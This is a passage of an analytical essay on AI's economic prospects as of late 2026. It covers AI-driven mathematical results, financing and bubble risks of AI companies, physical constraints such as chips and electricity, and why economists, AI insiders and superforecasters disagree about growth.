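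A closer test would compare AI with experienced salespeople or negotiators over several conversations, with enough at stake to make people suspicious. Researchers can't ethically let participants suffer serious harm, so they may never run the most informative version of this test. Real fraud might eventually provide better evidence. The guide noted in September 2025 that widely predicted AI manipulation of elections had not happened, but campaigns might fail to use a persuasive technology well, or use it without anyone noticing.

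### The mathematical results of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. Its model had tried about 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues report that it fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 percent, so it fully solved about 6 percent of the problems it tried. Each result used on average about three hours of the computing available to ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscribers, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

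Of the 372 results, 42 percent came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, so the model did more than search for cases that broke a conjecture.

One paper concerned the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. It says that the important zeros of a certain function, which determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced, all lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. Until October, nobody had excluded zeros from more than a thin, narrowing region along each edge of the strip. The model excluded them from an eighth of the strip's width on each side. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) quotes the mathematician Tim Santens, who had thought such a result "complete science fiction".

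Proving the hypothesis itself took only about six more weeks. Djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, credits the proof, dated 20 November, to Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge working with internal Claude models. Djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

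These results strongly support Alexander's side of the argument about human limits. Many able mathematicians had worked on some of these problems for decades, with computers to help them, but were nowhere near the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would far surpass people at "relatively few" real-world cognitive tasks. Mathematical research may be one of them, but it is a much larger and more creative field than chess. The model also found a connection that fast calculation alone would not have revealed. Roman Sauer, another mathematician quoted by Proofs and Prompts, found that it had used a technique from his own work in solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart".

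Mathematics is unusually suited to AI, though, because a proof needs no experiment and is itself the finished product, whereas a new drug design still has to be tested in people. We should take seriously the possibility of similar advances in other fields where a computer can check most of the answer, such as programming or parts of chip design. Success in mathematics is much weaker evidence of what AI can achieve in medicine, and weaker still for economic policy, where checking an answer takes years.

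Mathematical success also doesn't bring much power by itself. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. He expects some uses to follow once people understand the ideas, as has happened with earlier mathematics, unless people leave both understanding and applying them to AI.

Software security has a shorter path from discovery to use, because an attacker can sometimes turn a newly found flaw into a working attack without building anything physical. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that researchers are disclosing more flaws, and that AI is credited with most of the increase in some widely used programs but only a small share in others. Lists of flaws that attackers have exploited are growing much more slowly, perhaps because most of the new flaws are minor or because firms fix them in time.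 Either way, even in software security, a discovery doesn't automatically change anything outside the computer.

### How much physical limits rule out

*Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy, argues more generally that claims about superintelligence ignore physical and economic limits. An AI runs on chips, which need factories, electricity, cooling and someone to pay for them. However well it reasons, it also needs energy and either machines or willing people to change anything outside its data centre.

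This is a strong objection to the idea that intelligence alone could bring unlimited power. It is also a reminder that the effects of superintelligence depend heavily on how many copies of an AI can run, at what speed and at what cost, none of which the term specifies.

Most of the exceptionalist arguments, however, don't depend on AI having unlimited power. Amodei's forecast of rapid medical progress allows for physical limits, and Alexander and his colleagues accept that irreducible error exists. The argument that machines could supply labour doesn't even depend on AI being smarter than people, only on it doing their work about as well for less money. So the forecasting and persuasion predictions could both be right, and explosive growth would still be possible.

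Physical limits can also be real but too distant to settle the argument. The Earth receives roughly 9,000 times as much energy from sunlight as people use. If energy use grew by 30 percent a year, it would match that sunlight in about 35 years. People couldn't collect all the sunlight, and waste heat would cause serious trouble sooner, so growth at that rate can't last for centuries. But ten years of such growth would multiply energy use by about 14, to less than a five-hundredth of the energy in sunlight.

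The more immediate limits are how quickly people can build power stations, chip factories and robots, which depends more on money and engineering than on the laws of physics. To rule out a decade of explosive growth, a critic would have to show that one of these inputs will run short within that decade and that AI can't find a substitute in time.

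## Whether AI companies are free of market discipline and supply limits

Chip factories and power stations cost money, and payments from customers eventually have to cover that cost. A company can run at a loss for years if investors expect profits later, but those investors could put their money elsewhere.

Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips with money that costs it 10 percent a year. If the chips earn income for five years, they have to bring in about $2.6 billion a year after running costs. If newer chips make them obsolete after three years, they have to bring in $4 billion a year. Railway investors in the nineteenth century also overspent, but their track lasted for decades. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) lists short chip replacement cycles and uncertain demand for AI among the medium-term risks to the economy.

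Competition makes it harder for AI companies to recover development costs. If two companies sell equally good models, customers choose the cheaper one, so each company gains by undercutting the other until the price barely covers the cost of running the model. That leaves almost nothing to pay for developing it.

### Why innovators need a temporary monopoly

One answer to this problem is a temporary monopoly, which a patent or trade secret can provide. In Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours*, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell explains that even in fast-moving technologies, new inventions have to arrive slowly enough for each one to earn back its cost before the next replaces it. He worries about AI because developers have so little protection that customers switch when someone soon releases a better model.

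Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop, earns $500 million a month above its running costs while it is the best available, and earns nothing after that. It needs four months in the lead to break even. The developer makes $1 billion if rivals take six months to overtake the model, but loses $500 million if they take three. A developer who foresees that loss won't build the model.

This could limit recursive self-improvement even if chips were plentiful, since AI that speeds up research also helps rivals catch up. But such AI would also make each model cheaper to develop. If the lead shrank from six months to three while the cost fell from $2 billion to $1 billion, the developer would still make $500 million. This is a problem only if leads shrink faster than costs.

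Trammell himself thinks a shortage of research effort is closer to the main limit on growth. Rivalry can also cause too much investment. In his online shopping example, Amazon's owners could make billions from being slightly ahead of Walmart, which could justify spending billions on logistics even if shoppers would have been almost as well off without Amazon. Similarly, an AI company's revenue can greatly exceed what its model adds to the economy if customers would otherwise have used a rival's model that was nearly as good.

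Recent sales show that an AI company's lead can be short. OpenAI released GPT-6 in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 in November. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 took 5.9 percent of what customers spent on access to models through their own software, compared with 23.9 percent for GPT-6 at the same stage.

The main reply is that demand has grown fast enough to pay for the race. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. The company took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing at the end of 2025, and just over two dollars by the second quarter of 2026. The number of businesses paying it more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in a year. Anthropic didn't need a long monopoly for this because the market grew faster than rivals could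 divide it up, but that protection lasts only while demand keeps growing quickly.

### The bubble case

Storm (2025), in *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy*, argued that investment in AI had become a bubble that was about to burst. Storm wrote that companies were building enormous data centres because they expected larger models to lead to artificial general intelligence. In Storm's view, larger models had stopped getting much better, so generative AI had peaked and the data centres wouldn't pay for themselves.

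The second step had some support in September 2025. GPT-5 had disappointed its users. Researchers at Apple had found that leading models failed a children's puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, even when given the method for solving it. A widely reported MIT study had found that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Storm did accept that more specialised AI was useful, for example in predicting protein structures.

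The belief that generative AI had peaked was wrong. Storm thought language models couldn't create new explanatory knowledge, but Djbinder records that 14 months later an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis. The crash Storm considered imminent also hadn't happened by early December 2026. But a bubble can form around good technology, so the failure of this argument doesn't settle whether AI is in one.

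*Understanding the LLM Bubble*, a February 2026 essay in American Affairs, cites forecasts that OpenAI would lose $31 billion through 2026 and $113 billion through 2028, before counting a $300 billion computing deal with Oracle. Only 3 percent of people using ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot paid for them, and the big cloud companies might need more than $2 trillion of revenue by 2030 to justify their planned spending. The essay questions whether customers who paid $4 billion in 2024 would soon pay hundreds of billions. It also claims that language models can't become much more capable, but its financial case can stand without that claim.

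It compares OpenAI with Uber, which lost $33 billion over fourteen years while its investors prepared to sell their shares to the public. It also describes three bubbles that support one another: too much investment in data centres, overpriced shares, and political expectations that AI will provide the country's future growth. A collapse could do so much damage partly because governments might have planned around growth that never came. The Uber comparison is less helpful than it looks, though, because Uber eventually became profitable.

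The essay is plainly wrong to say that data-centre investment is now a larger part of GDP than all consumer spending, which makes up about two thirds of the US economy. The intended claim is presumably that data centres contributed more to growth. Even that needs care, because Carpinelli and colleagues find that AI investment added much less to US growth in 2025 than it did to spending, since the United States imports so much of the hardware.

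### What the companies' accounts show

OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at an annual rate, which partly answers the essay's question about customers. The table draws on Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), with valuations from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

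| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | almost 50% | about 47% |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |
| Valuation in November | $1.25 trillion, in a private funding round | $1.75 trillion, after one day of public trading |

The revenue figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

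Forecasts in American Affairs implied that OpenAI would spend about $1.50 for each dollar of revenue in 2026. In the third quarter it spent $2.09, excluding $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including that pay, it spent $2.35, slightly more than the $2.25 it spent in 2024. OpenAI's losses therefore fit the bubble case rather well, though revenue has fit it badly.

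High growth and large losses can go together because an AI company pays for its next model while it sells the current one. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a model this year, and next year the model earns $2 billion above its running costs. The company has doubled its money, but if it also spends $4 billion on a successor that year, its accounts show a $2 billion loss. Whether that spending is sensible depends on how well the successor sells. Each model costs more than the last, so a company can profit from several and still go bankrupt when one fails.

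Some reported losses also have little to do with the business. Anthropic lost $80 billion in the first half of 2026 under standard accounting rules, mostly because it had issued notes that investors could exchange for shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and the rules count that increase as a loss. Tully excludes this and some other items and calculates an operating profit of $1.6 billion. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that a similar charge made up $34 billion of Anthropic's $42 billion loss in 2025. Tully's profit figure is too flattering, though, because it also leaves out the shares that Anthropic gives its staff, which are a real cost to its other owners.

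Anthropic's risk comes more from its spending commitments. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, reports that it has committed to spend $900 billion on computing and infrastructure in the coming years, including $70 billion in the next twelve months. The $70 billion is about equal to a year of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Tully examined $630 billion of these contracts and found that Anthropic can't cancel 70 percent of them by value, even if it doesn't use the capacity.

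OpenAI shows how quickly an AI company's revenue growth can stop. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and some 20 percent below its target. The company expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, 80 percent more than it forecast in January according to 虎嗅网, and another $40 billion next year. It has also cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion.

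OpenAI isn't about to run out of money. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for about three years at the current rate if all of it is available to spend. The company says its business is growing rapidly, and more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT. Annualised revenue has also been flat for only two months, and companies calculate it in different ways.

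The likely reasons for the plateau matter more than its length. Forlini describes a poorly received model and strong competition from Anthropic, Google and a new open model from Amazon. This looks much more like Trammell's problem, in which customers leave a developer for a better model, than like the peak Storm described. If customers had decided that AI wasn't useful, sales should have weakened across the industry.

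### Why a crash wouldn't show that AI is weak

Anthropic's valuation doesn't depend on explosive economic growth. At $1.75 trillion, the company is worth about 26 times its annualised revenue. To return 8 percent a year to shareholders over ten years, it would need to reach annual revenue of about $750 billion, which means growing 27 percent a year. This assumes that it issues no more shares, and that at the end of the decade it keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit and is worth 20 times that profit. Such growth would be an extraordinary achievement for one company, but it could happen in an economy growing at 3 percent. It is also far from certain. If investors came to expect half as much revenue, the shares would lose about half their value, even with AI working very well.

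Debt makes the timing of profits more important. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Scherer expects large technology companies to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, and says a growing share of it is borrowed. Many of the loans fall due within a few years. An owner who has to repay a loan in the fifth year may be unable to do so if the data centre only becomes profitable in the seventh. Scherer therefore thinks a crash is possible even if AI eventually transforms the economy.

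This argument is much stronger than the rest of Scherer's case, which holds that language models are inherently unreliable and that every leading developer loses billions of dollars a year. But Anthropic generated cash in the first half of 2026. Still, many critics who underestimated the technology had a point about its financing.

A crash could leave useful infrastructure behind. If a lender took over a failed data centre and sold it for half its cost, the new owner could charge less for computing and still make a profit. Internet companies benefited similarly from cheap fibre-optic cable after the dot-com crash. But cable lasts for decades, whereas today's AI chips may be worth little after five years, so buyers would have to use them quickly.

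A market crash would still slow AI progress. Better models have depended on more chips, and far fewer investors would pay for those chips after losing money. Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, find that all the growth in capital spending and research funding among publicly traded US firms in 2025 came from the largest companies that were positive about AI. With so few companies responsible, the boom could end if a handful of boards changed their minds. Even people who are sure where AI is heading therefore have reason to treat finance as a constraint on its timing.

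### What interest rates imply

Share prices reflect what investors think of particular companies. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish looked for broader evidence of expectations about AI in real interest rates, meaning rates after subtracting inflation. People have less reason to save now if they expect AI to make them much richer or fear that it will kill them. In either case, borrowers should have to offer higher real rates to attract savings.

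A standard formula gives the size of the effect:

real interest rate = time preference + curvature × expected growth

Time preference is how much people prefer having something now to having it in a year. Curvature is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to someone as she gets richer. When curvature equals one, doubling a person's spending halves the value of an extra dollar to her.

With a time preference of 1 percent and a curvature of one, the real rate is 3 percent if expected growth is 2 percent, and 11 percent if expected growth is 10 percent. A saver who expects to be 10 percent richer next year expects a dollar to be worth about 10 percent less to her then than it is now. She also wants 1 percent for waiting, so she won't lend for less than about 11 percent.

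Actual rates are far from that. At the end of 2025, the US government's ten-year inflation-protected bonds paid roughly 2 percent a year, and its thirty-year ones paid a little over 2.5 percent. Ortutay reports that borrowing had become more expensive by November 2026, but attributes this partly to fears of inflation, which raise ordinary interest rates without necessarily raising real ones.

This is good evidence that investors as a whole don't confidently expect explosive growth, but weaker evidence that they consider it very unlikely. Suppose they see a 20 percent chance of 10 percent growth for the next thirty years, and otherwise expect 2 percent. If real interest rates would be 11 percent with the boom and 3 percent without it, the weighted average is 4.6 percent. But a bond's price depends mostly on the slow-growth case, because that is when its owner will most need the money. The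 correct thirty-year rate is therefore about 3.7 percent, only 0.7 points higher than if investors saw no chance of a boom. Real rates can easily move that much for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an ageing population or heavy government borrowing.

The test also assumes that savers expect to share in the growth. An office worker who thinks AI will take her job has reason to save more, and perhaps to buy shares while she still has wages. If millions of people did the same, their saving would push interest rates down. Companies that borrow to build data centres push rates up, so the two effects could partly cancel out.

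The curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra spending loses value as people get richer, is uncertain too. Trammell points out that more of the same goods satisfies people less and less, but new goods can make extra spending valuable again. He is discussing how much risk people will accept, but the point applies equally to saving. Someone who expected to be able to buy a cure for ageing in 2040 might save hard for it, however rich she expected to be.

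Finally, investors may be wrong. Someone who is sure rates will rise can bet against long-term bonds, and enough such bets would correct the price. But she earns nothing until other investors agree with her, which could take years, and she could run out of money first. Markets have also been too optimistic. Ten-year real rates in the United States reached about 4 percent at the height of the dot-com boom, and the growth that followed was disappointing.

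### Chips and memory

Money alone can't produce more chips immediately. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* argues that every exponential trend eventually flattens, as the steady improvement of chips did when heat became a problem. The next decade of AI depends on which limits are near.

Shortages usually raise prices, and the clearest example in 2026 is memory. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory to hold a model while it runs. Carollo and colleagues report that the prices of memory chips and other direct inputs to data centres have risen and may keep rising while demand exceeds what factories can produce. Together with higher software prices, these increases have raised overall US inflation.

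Rising prices also mean spending figures overstate how quickly computing capacity is growing. Scherer's numbers imply that investment in AI infrastructure rose by 59 percent in 2026. If the equipment cost 20 percent more, companies bought about 32 percent more of it.

High prices encourage manufacturers to expand, and investors are willing to fund them. The memory maker SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion from a share offering in July, one of the largest ever. New factories take years to build, but until they open, developers can get more from the chips they have. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year, a larger gain than a 59 percent rise in spending would bring. The memory shortage is therefore a serious limit now, but probably a temporary one.

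The shortage of computing capacity also shields AI companies from price competition, because a company with spare capacity can charge well above its running costs. If factories caught up with demand, this competition would increase. That could speed up the use of AI but make it harder for developers to repay their investors.

### Electricity and local opposition

The cost of electricity is a much smaller problem than its availability. Suppose a data centre that uses one gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, costs $40 billion to build. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80 percent of a data centre's cost. If that equipment lasts five years, it costs $6.4 billion a year before interest. Electricity to run the site constantly, at $60 per megawatt-hour, costs about $530 million a year. Even if the price of electricity tripled, the increase would be about a sixth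 of the equipment's annual cost.

An AI company can therefore outbid almost anyone for power, but it still has to wait for someone to build power stations and connect its site to the grid, which can take years. Waiting is expensive because the chips lose value even when idle. This limit is harder to measure than the memory shortage because a company that can't get a connection may build elsewhere or not at all, and prices don't reflect that loss.

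The companies' ability to pay is also one reason people object to them. When a data centre outbids its neighbours for electricity, or a utility builds new power lines for it, household bills can rise. American Affairs says local residents have already paid much of the cost of supplying data centres through their electricity bills and tax subsidies.

In November 2026, voters in Texas and Georgia, two large states that offer incentives for data centres, elected governors who had promised to halt new ones. Whether the governors can keep that promise will depend on their legal powers and their legislatures, and companies that have already started building may be able to finish.

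A ban in two states would probably move most construction elsewhere, where companies would have to wait again for power. A national moratorium, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez support, would be much harder to avoid. Companies could build abroad, but they would have to find sites and power there, and the US government restricts exports of the most advanced chips.

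## Who expects what, and why the groups do not converge

Bernie Sanders and Dario Amodei expect AI to have similar effects on jobs, although Sanders wants to stop companies building data centres and Amodei's company is helping to pay for them. Sanders's office has warned that AI could replace nearly 100 million jobs over ten years. Amodei thinks it could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) puts Amodei among "the alarmed", along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft.

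The exceptionalist view has a hopeful version and a fearful one, which differ over whether people would stay in control of AI and who would get the income. The AI Futures Project holds the fearful one. Thornhill's *Who's right about AI* describes a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that considers both. The paper's scenarios include human extinction, after which GDP is zero, but its central forecast is that AI might raise growth in US GDP per person to 2.1 percent a year for ten years.

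### Disagreement within each group

AI safety researchers often share the expectations of the executives they criticise, partly because the two groups have a common history. In *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues trace the field to several overlapping communities interested in effective altruism (using evidence to do the most good), the very long-term future, and risks to humanity's survival. Web forums and career advice drew people in, and forecasting, research and prize competitions gave them shared work. Many then took jobs in AI companies, universities and policy organisations, so the same ideas about where AI was heading reached people who build it and people who want to restrain it. That history can explain why a belief spread, but it doesn't show that the belief is wrong, because people in fields that turn out to be right also learn from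 one another.

Technology investors are more divided about AI than their spending suggests. Tawil classes the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan as "the excited", who expect AI to create more work for people than it eliminates. Their view on jobs is closer to the usual account of earlier technologies than to Amodei's view. Ferguson (2026), who also invests in technology, writes in *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It* that young technologists are too optimistic and mainstream economists have tunnel vision.

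Economists range from Daron Acemoglu, who expects very little extra growth, to Anton Korinek, who thinks human labour could become optional. Among academic critics, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, while Watters doubts that it works as advertised. Superforecasters are cautious as a group, but Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster in a recent survey, forecast US growth of 32 percent a year between 2030 and 2050, which would make the economy roughly 260 times larger.

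### A gap in the middle of the forecasts

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve are 2.8 percentage points or less, and the other two are 18 and 30 points.

The two high figures describe what would happen if AI could do nearly everything. The figure of 18 comes from a scenario by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines take over all work within 20 years and wages fall by about 85 percent. Korinek also co-wrote the estimate of 2.8, which assumes only that AI makes office workers 30 percent more productive and speeds up innovation. The figure of 30 comes from Epoch AI's GATE model, but Ege Erdil, who led the work, said he didn't personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

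The low estimates are similar partly because they share a method. Four of them lie entirely below 0.3 points: Acemoglu's, the Penn Wharton Budget Model's, and two for Europe from economists at the International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank. All four use Acemoglu's framework or his 23 percent figure for profitable automation. If that figure is wrong, most of these estimates are wrong too.

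Cunningham also compared economists' forecasts with those of AI insiders, the people who build, fund or closely study the most advanced systems. He concluded that the two groups disagree "about the AI, not about the economics". In his view, economists expect less growth because they expect weaker AI, and they would forecast much more growth if they shared the insiders' beliefs about the technology.

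### What people forecast when they assume the same AI

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tested this idea between October 2025 and February 2026. They described three levels of AI in 2030 and asked people how likely each was and how fast the economy would grow in each. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory. AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

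The AI experts in this table are staff at AI companies and researchers who study AI policy. The growth figures are medians.

| | Average chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 | US growth, 2025–29 | US growth, 2045–49 | US growth, 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
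| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists and AI experts expected nearly the same progress in AI. Their growth forecasts differed more when they had to assume the same AI progress, but even then no group's median came near explosive growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a shorter account of the same survey, lists the economists' reasons: slow diffusion, ageing populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Among the fifth of respondents who expected the fastest growth, many predicted scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles. A few doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure, or that the United States would still exist.

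Karger and colleagues then broke down the variation in the economists' forecasts for 2030. About 84 percent came from each person's own uncertainty. Disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to growth accounted for 16 percent, and disagreement about how good AI would get accounted for only 0.3 percent. They conclude, contrary to Cunningham, that the dispute is mainly about economics.

The second figure is tiny because the typical economist thought rapid AI progress would add less than one percentage point to growth. Economists in the top quarter gave the rapid scenario at least a 20 percent chance, and those in the bottom quarter gave it less than 7 percent. Because the effect is so small, that 13-point difference in probability changes expected growth by only about a tenth of a point. For someone who thinks rapid progress would bring 30 percent growth, the same difference changes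 expected growth by more than three and a half points.

Both findings could be right, because Cunningham compared economists with insiders who expect explosive growth, while Karger and colleagues mostly explained why economists differ from one another. But their survey rules out the simplest form of Cunningham's claim, since most economists who imagine cheap, reliable AI that outperforms people at most tasks still don't forecast explosive growth.

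The survey probably missed the most confident insiders. About 3 percent of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed it, and the final sample included only 27 people from AI companies. The scenarios were also broad enough that two people could picture quite different AI when reading the same one. And respondents could see a chart of past growth while they answered, which may have pulled their forecasts towards past rates.

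### Surveys of the public and of AI researchers

Anthropic's survey of 10,980 US adults shows a hint of that last problem. Korinek and colleagues asked respondents when AI would be able to do eight cognitive tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would replace workers or help them, and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs. They didn't ask about growth. When they put the median answers into their model, the result was close to their "substantial" scenario.

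Spread over six years, that scenario's 8 percent gain in GDP is about 1.3 points of extra growth a year. But members of the public who gave Karger and colleagues a growth rate directly said 2.4 percent, the same as the recent average. The two surveys questioned different people, and some may have expected an ageing population to cancel out AI's contribution. Many people probably also hold beliefs about AI that imply faster growth than they would predict. If so, part of the disagreement about growth arises because the same person would give different answers to different questions.

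AI researchers give similarly mixed answers. The most recent large survey, from 2023, had 2,778 respondents. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Wording can shift answers about the same milestone by ten to 15 years, which is far too little to explain the 69-year gap between the two dates. If the answers are taken at face value, the typical AI researcher expected employers to keep needing people for two generations after machines became better at everything, a longer delay than most economists propose. Many respondents would presumably give earlier dates today.

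### Debates that changed few minds

If groups disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments, a long discussion should narrow the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes such a discussion, held between June and October 2022 among 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other global dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

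For one question, the superforecasters and AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in at least one year before 2100. At the start, the superforecasters' median was 5 percent and the AI experts' was 25 percent. After months of debate, the AI experts' median was still 25 percent and the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5 percent, so the ratio between them had doubled from five to ten.

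The two sides were much closer on whether artificial general intelligence would arrive. Superforecasters who answered gave a 75 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say it existed by 2100, and the experts gave 86 percent. Only about a dozen experts answered, so their exact figure means little. But Karger and colleagues found the same pattern three years later, with people roughly agreeing about the AI and disagreeing about what it would do to the economy.

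In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller, more intensive version about catastrophe instead of growth. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who weren't spent dozens of hours on each other's arguments. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much towards the other.

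The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers should change their minds. One of the best they found was expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The two groups were much closer on the distant future, with the sceptics giving a 30 percent chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years and the concerned group giving 40 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about speed, as it is in the argument over growth.

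People also judge a surprising result by whether people they already trust agree with it. Scott Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he called it awkward that the superforecasters' and experts' estimates were both so far from his own and those of people he trusted, and he looked for reasons to doubt the tournament. That response is natural, and it can also help a community keep its beliefs when outsiders disagree.

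### Why the same evidence can leave people further apart

*Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?*, an August 2026 article in the magazine Asterisk, argues that the groups disagree because they start from different beliefs and the arguments are too weak to change their minds.

Some arithmetic shows how this can happen even if everyone is reasonable. A 2.5 percent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 39, and 25 percent is 1 to 3. Evidence that is four times as likely in a world heading for explosive growth as in a world that isn't should multiply each person's odds by four. Starting from the two medians after the 2022 debate:

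| Strength of the evidence | Superforecaster | AI expert | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.5% | 25% | 22.5 points |
| 4 times as likely | 9% | 57% | 48 points |
| 13 times as likely | 25% | 81% | 56 points |
| 100 times as likely | 72% | 97% | 25 points |

Fairly good evidence widens the gap in percentage points. To reach the expert's starting estimate, the superforecaster would need evidence 13 times as likely under one view as under the other. In the argument over catastrophe, the figure is about 200. An analogy with electricity or an extrapolated trend is much weaker evidence than that, and the two sides may not even agree on how strong it is.

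Early data from the job market have the same weakness. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and two co-authors, who found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 percent, relative to other workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall but no strong link to whether a firm had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Exposure is also hard to measure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure and found that they differed most for the jobs people most often call threatened, such as telemarketing and preparing tax returns.

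### Whether 2026 was strong enough

Some evidence from 2026 is much stronger than an analogy. Anyone who thought AI had peaked, or that mathematicians were near the limit of what any mind could do, should have changed their mind by November. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 both groups already expected AI to have a greater impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

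Evidence about AI's abilities changes people's growth forecasts only if they think growth depends on those abilities. Karger and colleagues compared their results with another panel's from February 2026. That panel thought rapid AI progress was more likely but made almost the same economic forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor can likewise accept all of AI's mathematical results from 2026 without expecting faster growth. People who do expect faster growth don't have to change their forecasts because of weak productivity figures, since productivity would also be weak at the start of a delayed surge.

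The doubled pace of research at Anthropic is harder for people who expect moderate growth to explain, since it suggests that one company, though an unusual one, has used AI to speed up its output greatly. The events of 2026 have probably narrowed the dispute about what AI can do, but Wladawsky-Berger (2026), who has written about AI's economic effects for years, finds far less agreement about those effects than about the technology.

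### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists published a short statement called "We Must Act Now". They included 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Korinek and Brynjolfsson were among the organisers. The statement makes three points:

- AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years.
- This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks such as mass job losses and opportunities such as much higher living standards.
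- Economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand these changes and steer AI towards complementing people.

A few years earlier, it would have been surprising for so many prominent economists to take seriously the possibility of a change larger than the Industrial Revolution. But the statement gives no growth rate, date or probability. Someone who thinks such a transformation has a 3 percent chance of happening can sign it as honestly as someone who thinks the chance is 60 percent, because even a 3 percent chance would justify a good deal of preparation. Korinek said economists were "driving in the fog", and Lichtenberg describes the statement as a demand for better ways of seeing what is coming, from people who admit they can't see it now.

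This is how Acemoglu could sign in the same month that he predicted AI would fully replace less than 5 percent of work within ten years. He had dismissed much of the talk about AI and productivity as "brainless", though he also said recent advances had made him more worried about near-term disruption. The third point is close to what he has argued for years. When he signed, he spoke of an "urgent need to redirect AI" and did not mention faster growth.

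## Whether incentives explain the beliefs

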